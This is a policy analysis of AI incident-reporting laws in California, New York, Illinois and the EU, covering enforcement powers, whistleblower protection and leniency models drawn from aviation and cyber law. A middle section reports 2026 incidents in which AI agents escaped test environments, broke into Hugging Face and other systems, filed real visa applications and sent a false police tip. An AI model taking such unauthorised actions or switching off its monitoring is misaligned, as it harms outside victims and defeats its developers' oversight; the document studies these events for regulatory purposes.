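Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer's engineers find logs strongly suggesting a reportable incident, and on 20 March they finish an investigation that confirms it. A report would be due in New York and Illinois by 4 March. If the developer persuades California that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, its report there is not due until 4 April. The EPA's Audit Policy prevents this delay in much the same way as New York's rule.

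Because the three states' definitions match, companies that operate in all three will probably work to the shorter deadline. California would still have no right to see the report as early as the other two states.

Developers have to include very little in an incident report. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a brief description may not answer, such as how the developer detected the incident, how long that took, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and whether any harm is continuing. All three states let developers amend their reports, but none requires them to do so when new facts emerge.

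New York has the best means of improving reporting because its office can make rules on additional reporting, including information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53, which lets it make regulations only to accept an equivalent federal reporting scheme in place of the state's own.

The laws also differ in whether and how reports reach the state attorney general, the only official who can sue a developer for failing to report. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other state agencies, while the office that receives reports in New York must consider sending them to the attorney general. In Illinois, the developer itself must send the report to the attorney general within 72 hours.

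Illinois's approach prevents an emergency agency from overlooking a violation, but a company may hesitate to write candidly to the official most likely to take it to court. None of the three laws prevents an attorney general from using a report as evidence. The exemptions from public records laws keep reports from journalists and competitors, but do not require a court to protect them in a lawsuit.

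New York can also share more of what it learns about unreleased models. Its office may send other government bodies incident reports and developers' summaries of risks from internal use. The California and Illinois laws expressly allow officials to pass on incident reports but do not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena argue that the summaries may be especially useful for national security and lose much of their value if only a state agency sees them.

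### What can a regulator do before it imposes a fine?

After receiving a report, a regulator will usually want to ask questions, check the answers, get the problem fixed and, if necessary, stop the model. The AI Act provides for all of these steps, but the state laws provide for very few.

| Step | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand answers from the company | Yes | No power for the office | Through rules | No power for the agency |
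| Examine the model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Make the company's promises binding | Yes | Only by settling a lawsuit | Only by settling a lawsuit | Only by settling a lawsuit |
| Require a repair | Yes | No | No | No |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fine | The Commission | The Attorney General, through a court | The Attorney General, through a court | The Attorney General, through a court |

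In Europe, the AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", an informal exchange with the provider. The Commission can then demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can request specific safety measures, or it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that offers adequate commitments during the dialogue can avoid further action, but the Commission may make those commitments binding.

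Stan notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information or refusing access for an evaluation, so it can't safely ignore these early steps. This arrangement is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

The EU AI Act still lacks some useful enforcement tools. It does not provide for a formal warning to a model provider, comparable to the NRC's notice of violation without a fine. It also sets no fixed reduction in the fine for a company that reports its own breach. The Commission must consider the breach's seriousness and duration, and the company's commitments, when it sets a fine, but a provider deciding whether to report can't work out in advance how much reporting would reduce it.

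In California, the next formal step after a report is a lawsuit. The attorney general can use general investigative powers to demand documents about suspected violations, but these are of little help when a dangerous incident may not have broken any rule. The Office of Emergency Services can ask the developer for more detail, but if the developer declines, the office can do nothing further under SB 53.

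Regulators in New York and Illinois can impose one small sanction without going to court. Both states forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there unless they file a statement of their ownership and contacts and pay their share of the regulator's costs. Neither law lists grounds for refusing or cancelling a statement, though the requirement resembles a licence. The regulator can charge $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. A developer that ignored the requirement for a year would pay $365,000 plus the fees it owed.

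Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or be paid according to the result. The auditor must report material departures from the rules on safety plans and transparency, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. The required audit does not cover the separate section on incident reporting, although auditors will assess internal controls and may come across incidents that the company never reported.

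The maximum fines differ far more than the procedures do. A developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the European Union, but at most $1 million for one violation in California. If it hid three incidents and a court counted them as successive violations, it could be fined up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York or Illinois.

These limits affect whether a company gains by reporting. In the earlier example of a company with high collateral costs, a full amnesty and a $1 million fine for silence made reporting worthwhile only if the chance of detection was above 56 per cent. The $3 million limit for repeat violations in New York and Illinois lowers this threshold to about 45 per cent, and a $600 million fine would lower it to less than 1 per cent. A company large enough to face that fine would probably also have much higher disclosure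 costs, and the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for one missing report. The European limit still allows fines large enough to make silence expensive, which the American limits often do not.

### Which employees can safely speak up?

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

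Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in the report. This makes it less likely that a middle manager will suppress a warning, but at a company with only a few safety researchers, the details of a report may reveal who made it.

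If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee can ask the court for a temporary order to stop the retaliation and may recover legal fees if they win.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 limited who was eligible for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Suppose a safety researcher and a product engineer both notice that a model can switch off its monitoring, but the company has broken no rule. SB 53 protects the researcher for warning the Attorney General if the researcher has reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. The engineer probably isn't protected, because California's general whistleblower law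 covers all employees but mainly concerns suspected violations of law.

SB 53 also omits the Office of Emergency Services from its list of protected recipients, even though the office receives incident reports and must accept them from the public. A worried employee might reasonably send a warning there first. Illinois, which copied much of California's whistleblower section, fixed this by adding its own emergency agency to the list. But it left out California's rules on the burden of proof and legal fees, so employees there will have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act for remedies.

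New York's final law has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts had one, along with outside audits. Employees in New York can use the state's general labour law, but they have no special channel for reporting AI risks.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. The directive protects contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. However, it covers breaches of the law but not every danger that is legal, so the product engineer in the example might have no protection in Europe either. It also works through the national laws of EU countries, so a worker dismissed by an American company in San Francisco would struggle to rely on it.

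These channels matter more where officials have few powers. An agency that can't inspect a laboratory often depends on an employee to learn that a company's report was incomplete.

### How California may widen its law

After the summer's incidents, even OpenAI asked for a stronger law. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company said in August that California should amend SB 53 to expand safeguards. The next month, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told officials to study four changes by 16 November:

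- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out regular audits
- having such organisations set the standards for independent checks of safety plans, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside tests of whether it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that developers had recently reported

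The last change would address the main gap in the current definition, but its effect would depend on how lawmakers defined loss of control. Arnold and Llerena warn that this term is hard to define. They recommend requiring developers to report anything unexpected that reveals advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that exposes a failure of safety or security. This would produce more reports, including some trivial ones, but they are short enough for developers to manage. Arnold and Llerena would keep narrower definitions for duties that take more work.

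Independent auditors based in AI labs would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. They could raise the chance of detection more than a new definition would, but setting them up will take time. The order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish application requirements for verification organisations under a law that Newsom had just signed, and until 1 December 2027 to begin a related scheme for AI auditors.

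The recommendations the Governor of California released on 18 November went beyond the order. They proposed state-written baseline safety standards and externally verified containment plans. They also proposed powers to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If legislators agree, California will have the strongest measure on an enforcement ladder. It would still need milder powers to question a company and order a repair, because a shutdown is too drastic for most incidents.

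None of this is law yet. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another executive order the following week to help agencies prepare (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). A special session of the legislature would allow the bills to take effect immediately, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably be the one to decide whether to call it. Becerra has promised independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

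California can't widen SB 53's definition of "critical safety incident" without the legislature. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review some definitions every year, including those of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". That review doesn't cover "critical safety incident", and the department can only make recommendations.

### What could change in Washington?

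Several general federal laws can already require an AI company to disclose an incident or hold it accountable for one, as Merken and Scarcella explain. A company listed on a stock exchange must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against a company that hides known weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. If an incident exposes personal data, state laws may also require the company to notify the people affected. These duties depend on losses to investors or consumers, so discovering a danger in an internal test may trigger none of them.

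Senators have proposed filling part of this gap. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, and its sponsor described it as a way to catch problems early. Another proposal would require companies to take reasonable care and let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that they are doing so. Officials could then ask for evidence before any harm occurred, which is one of the steps missing from the state laws.

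The Great American AI Act is the proposal closest to the existing state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft on 4 June 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). It would apply the approach of California, New York and Illinois nationwide, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes, and would override other state laws.

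A single national law would spare developers from sending several reports about the same incident. It could also make gaps in the state laws harder to fix. If Congress copied the current definition of a critical safety incident and barred states from going further, California could be unable to add loss-of-control incidents.

A modest law may be easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those closer to existing industry practice had passed. That comparison ended before the Hugging Face break-in, which has led both lawmakers and developers to ask for more regulation.

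The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements for frontier models. Crowell & Moring notes that an executive order set up a voluntary scheme but left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power brings a model under it. Such a scheme can give officials early access to information from willing companies, but a developer that wants to keep an incident quiet can decline to take part, and the scheme gives officials no power to compel it.

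## What happened after AI companies disclosed incidents in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their models had acted on other organisations' systems without permission. By 6 December, no authority had announced a finding, a fine or a settlement over any of them. But both companies were answering questions from the European Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and OpenAI was facing a lawsuit.

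### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the incident before the developer did. On 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its publicly available models.

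Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible for the break-in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI also notified the EU under the AI Act, according to an article linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

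OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Even a company eager to report would therefore have been late. Because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, OpenAI's admission is poor evidence of whether it would have come forward on its own. The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties only for companies that disclose before a regulator is about to find out, and an admission this late might not have qualified.

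Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). Others in the industry wanted more details. OpenAI responded on 24 July by promising a technical report but gave no date for it (Fortune, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). A few days later Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, whereas OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

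OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after its first admission. On the same day, two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Many of the key events fell in that week, but the limit meant the reviewers could not tell whether the company had missed earlier warning signs. The public had only OpenAI's own account on that question.

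### Incidents that took longer to surface

On 20 July, the day before it admitted the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a separate incident in which an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI had paused the model. At the end of July, Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

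Anthropic disclosed more incidents in October. It had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government. If Anthropic had noticed the May applications sooner, it might have prevented the ones in August.

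Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it.

Most of the Philadelphia delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident. OpenAI, however, was already investigating the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal during the month it waited to tell the government. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have removed most of the Australian delay but could have shortened the Philadelphia one by two weeks at most. To shorten it further, Anthropic would have had to check its models' activity more often, which none of the American reporting deadlines requires.

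These cases also differ from Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which a company knows what it has done. OpenAI and Anthropic each went at least a week, and in one case about two months, without knowing what their AI models had done to others. During that time, the victims were best placed to raise the alarm.

### How the authorities responded

| Who acted | What they did | Position on 6 December 2026 |
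|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Sent formal requests for information from August, with further questions in the autumn | Assessing the replies, and reportedly preparing formal investigations |
| Federal Trade Commission | Demanded documents on 14 October and testimony on 26 October | Investigation open, no findings announced |
| White House | Called for immediate disclosure in October and began designing a reporting process | Guidance published, but voluntary |
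| A legal non-profit | Sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in | No ruling reported |

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative.

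The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). Some of the questions were about copyright, and the survey was too broad to be a response to any one company's disclosure.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests about the incidents, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The topics included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

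By late November the Commission had asked both companies for further information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. A complete set of incident reports would have answered the first two questions. Four months after the first disclosures, the regulator with the strongest powers over frontier AI apparently still lacked an incident count it trusted.

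Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

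Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies when a model escapes during testing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official agreed in part, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in affected customers in the EU. If the official is right, a developer would be responsible under the Act for an escape only when it affects the EU market, so two equally careless tests could have different legal results depending on where the model went.

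If the Commission fines either company on this basis, the fine will be for poor precautions and not for the disclosure. The company may not find that distinction very comforting, since much of the evidence would come from its own documents.

The US FTC began its investigation in the summer and confirmed it at the end of September. In mid-October, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In each subpoena, which was more than 50 pages long, the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*).

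Investigators can compare a company's marketing materials with what its engineers wrote after an incident, and this is easier when the engineers wrote frankly. Hoefer warns that candid reports to the government could also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic warned the investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies but did not name the companies.

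A legal non-profit, rather than a regulator or the victim, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. Delangue's praise for OpenAI had not protected it from the suit, because others can sue a company even when the victim is satisfied with its response.

### What the White House asked for

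The White House called for immediate disclosure in October, after Anthropic gave its account of the visa forms. A few days later, its Super Intelligence Force picked a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to work out how developers should tell the federal government when a model has caused a breach or another incident.

Three federal agencies issued voluntary guidance a day later on handling incidents that arise while a developer trains or evaluates AI agents. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. Such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into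 misbehaving.

This definition is much wider than the one in SB 53. The visa applications seem to fit it easily, although they hurt nobody and it would be hard to argue that they showed an increased risk of catastrophe. The guidance also covers near misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and sets up channels for sharing information about them with the three agencies. Developers should keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, investigate root causes, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

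A developer that followed all this advice would produce the kind of record that the FTC was demanding. The White House's call for disclosure and the FTC's subpoenas came within about a week of each other. A government can want both, but a company's lawyers would want to know whether a near miss described to one agency could appear in another agency's case.

### Was disclosure punished?

Neither company had paid a penalty by early December. Although an investigation is not a penalty, it requires lawyers to assemble documents and executives to prepare testimony, and it may make investors nervous. These are collateral costs in the terms of the reporting condition.

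It is harder to say whether the companies would have avoided these consequences by staying silent. OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face break-in secret, because the victim had found it. Anthropic's models had left traces on the State Department's website and in the Philadelphia police's tip system, and officials might eventually have investigated them. The European survey reached dozens of companies that had not disclosed anything comparable, so staying silent would not have prevented the AI Office's questions.

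It is unclear whether disclosing an incident made a company more likely to be investigated in 2026, because nobody knows how many companies had incidents and kept quiet. Suppose ten developers each have an incident. Four report theirs, and outsiders expose two of the other six. If regulators investigate every incident they hear about, they will investigate all four companies that reported but only two of the six that didn't. The public will see only the six incidents that were investigated, so reporting will seem to make no difference. In October, members of the EU's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office, raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported.

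The harshest official action of the year followed a report by researchers at Amazon rather than a self-report. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both models for all its users. The Amazon researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and received no detailed explanation beforehand.

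An administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with its models, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If that was the real reason, the government was reacting to what the company did after it learned of the flaw, much as responsive regulation recommends, though it skipped most of the milder penalties that the theory would try first. The case is consistent with the idea that a company fares worse when someone else reports its failure. But it is only one case, it involved a weakness in a product on sale rather than an escape during a test, and the government had no clear procedure for treating a self-report differently.

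Anthropic reported the visa applications on its own initiative, while OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had announced it. Yet Anthropic is the only company that the FTC has named as receiving demands for testimony. Curi sees this as support for Anthropic's warning to investors that it would probably remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny. Politics may explain the difference better than disclosure does. Whatever the cause, rival developers could see no benefit to Anthropic from coming forward.

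The record does not show that authorities either punished or rewarded disclosure. Neither the Commission nor the FTC has said publicly how much a company's candour will count in its favour, so a developer with a new incident in December 2026 would have to guess.

### Did companies keep reporting?

Anthropic kept disclosing incidents after the scrutiny began. When it published its October incidents, the AI Office had already sent its first requests and the FTC had confirmed its investigation. On its face, this is evidence that investigations do not stop companies from reporting.

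There are reasons to give this evidence limited weight. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it risked lawsuits from investors if it hid a serious problem. It could also expect investigators to demand its incident records before long, so the October disclosures may reflect a high chance of detection as much as a willingness to be open. The disclosed events also caused little damage. Stronger evidence would come from an incident that did serious harm, stayed entirely inside the company, and came to light only because the company reported it. None of the incidents described here meets all three conditions.

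Counting disclosures will not resolve the question, for the reason Alder's second year illustrated. It would be more useful to measure how long a company takes to notice an incident, how long it then takes to tell the people affected, and how often someone else finds the incident first. The Philadelphia case gives approximate dates for the first two. If developers had to include those dates in every report, a regulator could see within a year or two whether its investigations were slowing companies down.

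### What employees can tell outside evaluators

Regulators also depend on what employees tell outsiders, including evaluators such as METR and Redwood. An evaluator that cannot legally demand documents learns only what the company gives it and what the company's employees are willing to explain.

Suppose a developer fires a researcher for giving an evaluator details of an incident that company policy kept confidential. The developer may have good grounds, because it has legitimate secrets and an employee could mishandle them while trying to help. But if other employees conclude that speaking frankly to an evaluator can get them fired, they will be more careful about what they say, and the evaluator will learn less about the next incident.

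When workers at the Millstone nuclear plant had reason to fear speaking up, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order the plant's owner to bring in an outside monitor. No AI regulator in the United States has a comparable power.

The whistleblower rules offer little help here because SB 53's list of who can receive protected reports does not include private evaluators. To be sure of the law's protection, an employee must go to the authorities, even when an evaluator already working with the company could understand the problem sooner.

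## What protection should a self-report earn?

Lawmakers can choose from five main forms of protection if they want developers to know in advance what they would gain by reporting an incident. Other industries have tried most of them.

Suppose Alder, a fictional developer, reports that one of its agents escaped from a test and wiped the records of a medical supplier, which lost $4 million. The report reveals that Alder's staff had skipped a containment test promised in its safety plan. The fine for that breach is $1 million.

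| Protection | What it does for Alder | What the public may lose | How a company could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is not an admission | Little, because the regulator can still use the report to prove the breach | Almost nothing | Hard to abuse |
| Confidentiality | Keeps the report from rivals and the press, but the fine stays at $1 million | Warnings, and a way to check on the regulator | Reporting a scandal in order to keep it secret |
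| A smaller penalty | Cuts the fine to, say, $250,000 | Some deterrence | Breaking a rule on purpose, then confessing |
| Use immunity | Makes the regulator prove the skipped test from other evidence | Cases that depend on the report | Filling the report with damaging facts to keep them out of a case |
| No penalty | Removes the fine | Deterrence of any breach that companies are willing to report | Treating a report as permission |

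Under all five, the supplier can still sue Alder and the regulator can still order Alder to suspend its tests, unless the law expressly prevents this.

### Non-admission, secrecy and discounts

A non-admission clause lets a company report before it knows whether it was at fault. The EU's code of practice contains one, and the Commission takes the same position in its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The clause has few enough drawbacks to include in any reporting law, but it won't reassure a company that already suspects it broke a rule.

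Confidentiality reduces the collateral harm from reporting, which may matter more to a developer than the fine. Kolt and colleagues proposed removing developers' names from some reports before sharing them with other developers and outside experts, while letting the government see the names. They acknowledge that readers might still identify a developer from the tests it describes. With so few frontier developers, this will often be easy.

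Secrecy can also hide dangers from the people exposed to them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting systems in nine American industries, Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public.

A smaller penalty for a self-reported breach still provides some deterrence. A regulator can also take back whatever the company gained from the breach, as the EPA can under its Audit Policy, so that companies have less reason to break a rule with a plan to confess later.

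### Keeping the report out of the case

Under use immunity, the regulator can still punish a breach that it can prove without the report. Suppose the regulator would have a 30 per cent chance of discovering and proving Alder's skipped test if Alder stayed silent. If the report gave investigators no help, that chance would still be 30 per cent, and Alder would expect to pay $300,000 whether it reported or not. This is the break-even penalty in Kaplow and Shavell's model, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate the detection probability to reach it.

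In practice, investigators learn from the report where to look. If this raised their chance of proving the breach to 90 per cent, reporting would cost Alder $600,000 more than silence. A law can prevent this by also excluding any evidence that investigators found because of the report. American criminal law gives this stronger protection to witnesses whom the government compels to testify, but the protection can ruin a prosecution. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a former White House aide, because the trial judge had not made sure that other witnesses' evidence was unaffected by North's immunised testimony to Congress.

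Germany applies a form of use immunity to data breaches. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that loses control of personal data must normally notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the breach. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows the authorities to use this notice against the organisation only with its consent, both in proceedings to fine it (section 43(4)) and in criminal proceedings (section 42(4)). Because the notice is compulsory, using it without consent would force organisations to incriminate themselves.

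The German rule does not excuse the poor security behind a breach. The chat service Knuddels reported its own breach after hackers stole the data of about 330,000 users, whose passwords it had stored unencrypted. In November 2018 the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg fined Knuddels €20,000, one of the first German fines under the regulation, and cited its openness and rapid improvements as reasons for keeping the fine low. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule also excludes evidence that an authority finds by following up a notice, so a company can't be sure how much protection it will get.

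The American Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) distinguishes the report from the underlying conduct in more detail. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a major cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Federal, state and local authorities may not take enforcement action using information they obtained solely through such a report, unless they accept it in place of a report they require themselves. Nobody may use the report, or any record the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. But investigators and claimants can still obtain the company's ordinary logs and emails, even if the company copies them into the report.

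A company that fails to report has less protection. CISA can demand information and then issue a subpoena, and it can pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors.

These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. Overlapping requirements are part of the difficulty. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 cyber reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) recommends harmonising them by tying each one to a public purpose.

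CIRCIA mainly protects organisations that someone else has attacked. A developer whose own agent carried out an attack has a weaker claim to leniency, though the government needs its report just as much.

### Aviation's promise of no penalty

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake and warned colleagues, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead.

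When pilots and other aviation workers report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA removes their names, and the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement. The limit on enforcement does not cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes on to the authorities.

The FAA will also waive a fine or licence suspension for a violation that it discovers in some other way, provided that:

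- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it

Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and radar records the mistake. If the pilot reports it to NASA in time, the FAA can put a violation on the pilot's record but will not suspend the licence. If the pilot makes and reports the same mistake three years later, the FAA still can't use the report, but it can suspend the licence on the radar evidence. A repeat violation therefore limits leniency for the conduct but leaves the report protected.

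Wei and Heim attribute the success of ASRS partly to these guarantees and partly to the FAA's early consultation with the industry. The system has received more than two million reports, though that number does not measure how much safer the system has made flying. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

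The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects individuals, so the FAA's programmes for airlines are a closer model for AI developers. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report mistakes to a committee with representatives from the airline, the FAA and usually a union. The committee can recommend retraining instead of punishment. Almost no AI companies have a union that could join such a committee.

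The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program spares an airline a fine if the airline reports its own violation immediately, before the agency learns of it elsewhere. The violation must be inadvertent and must not cast doubt on the airline's fitness to operate. The airline must also stop the violation at once and make a lasting fix that satisfies the FAA.

Southwest Airlines showed how this programme could go wrong. In March 2007 it disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. Stopping the violation at once would have meant grounding them, but the airline flew them on about 1,450 more flights with an FAA supervisor's agreement. Some turned out to have cracks. After two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by having someone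 other than the official handling the disclosure confirm that the danger has ended.

In 2015 the FAA extended its leniency to mistakes that its own inspectors find. Inspectors now usually respond to honest errors with advice, training or better procedures, and keep penalties mainly for people who are reckless, break rules deliberately or refuse to correct a problem. The Government Accountability Office found in *Aviation Safety* (2020) that the FAA had not evaluated whether the change was improving safety and had not put a single office in charge of overseeing it. Aviation therefore offers AI regulators well-tested conditions for protecting reports, but little measured evidence that putting compliance before penalties improves safety.

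### Should one system both learn and punish?

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People report mistakes more freely to a body that can't punish them, but accountability usually requires a regulator that can. One solution is to run a separate system for each goal.

Near misses are the obvious candidates for the gentler system because they harm nobody and are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 per cent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better and that overly broad reporting duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking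 Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would also make reporting voluntary for near misses, but compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

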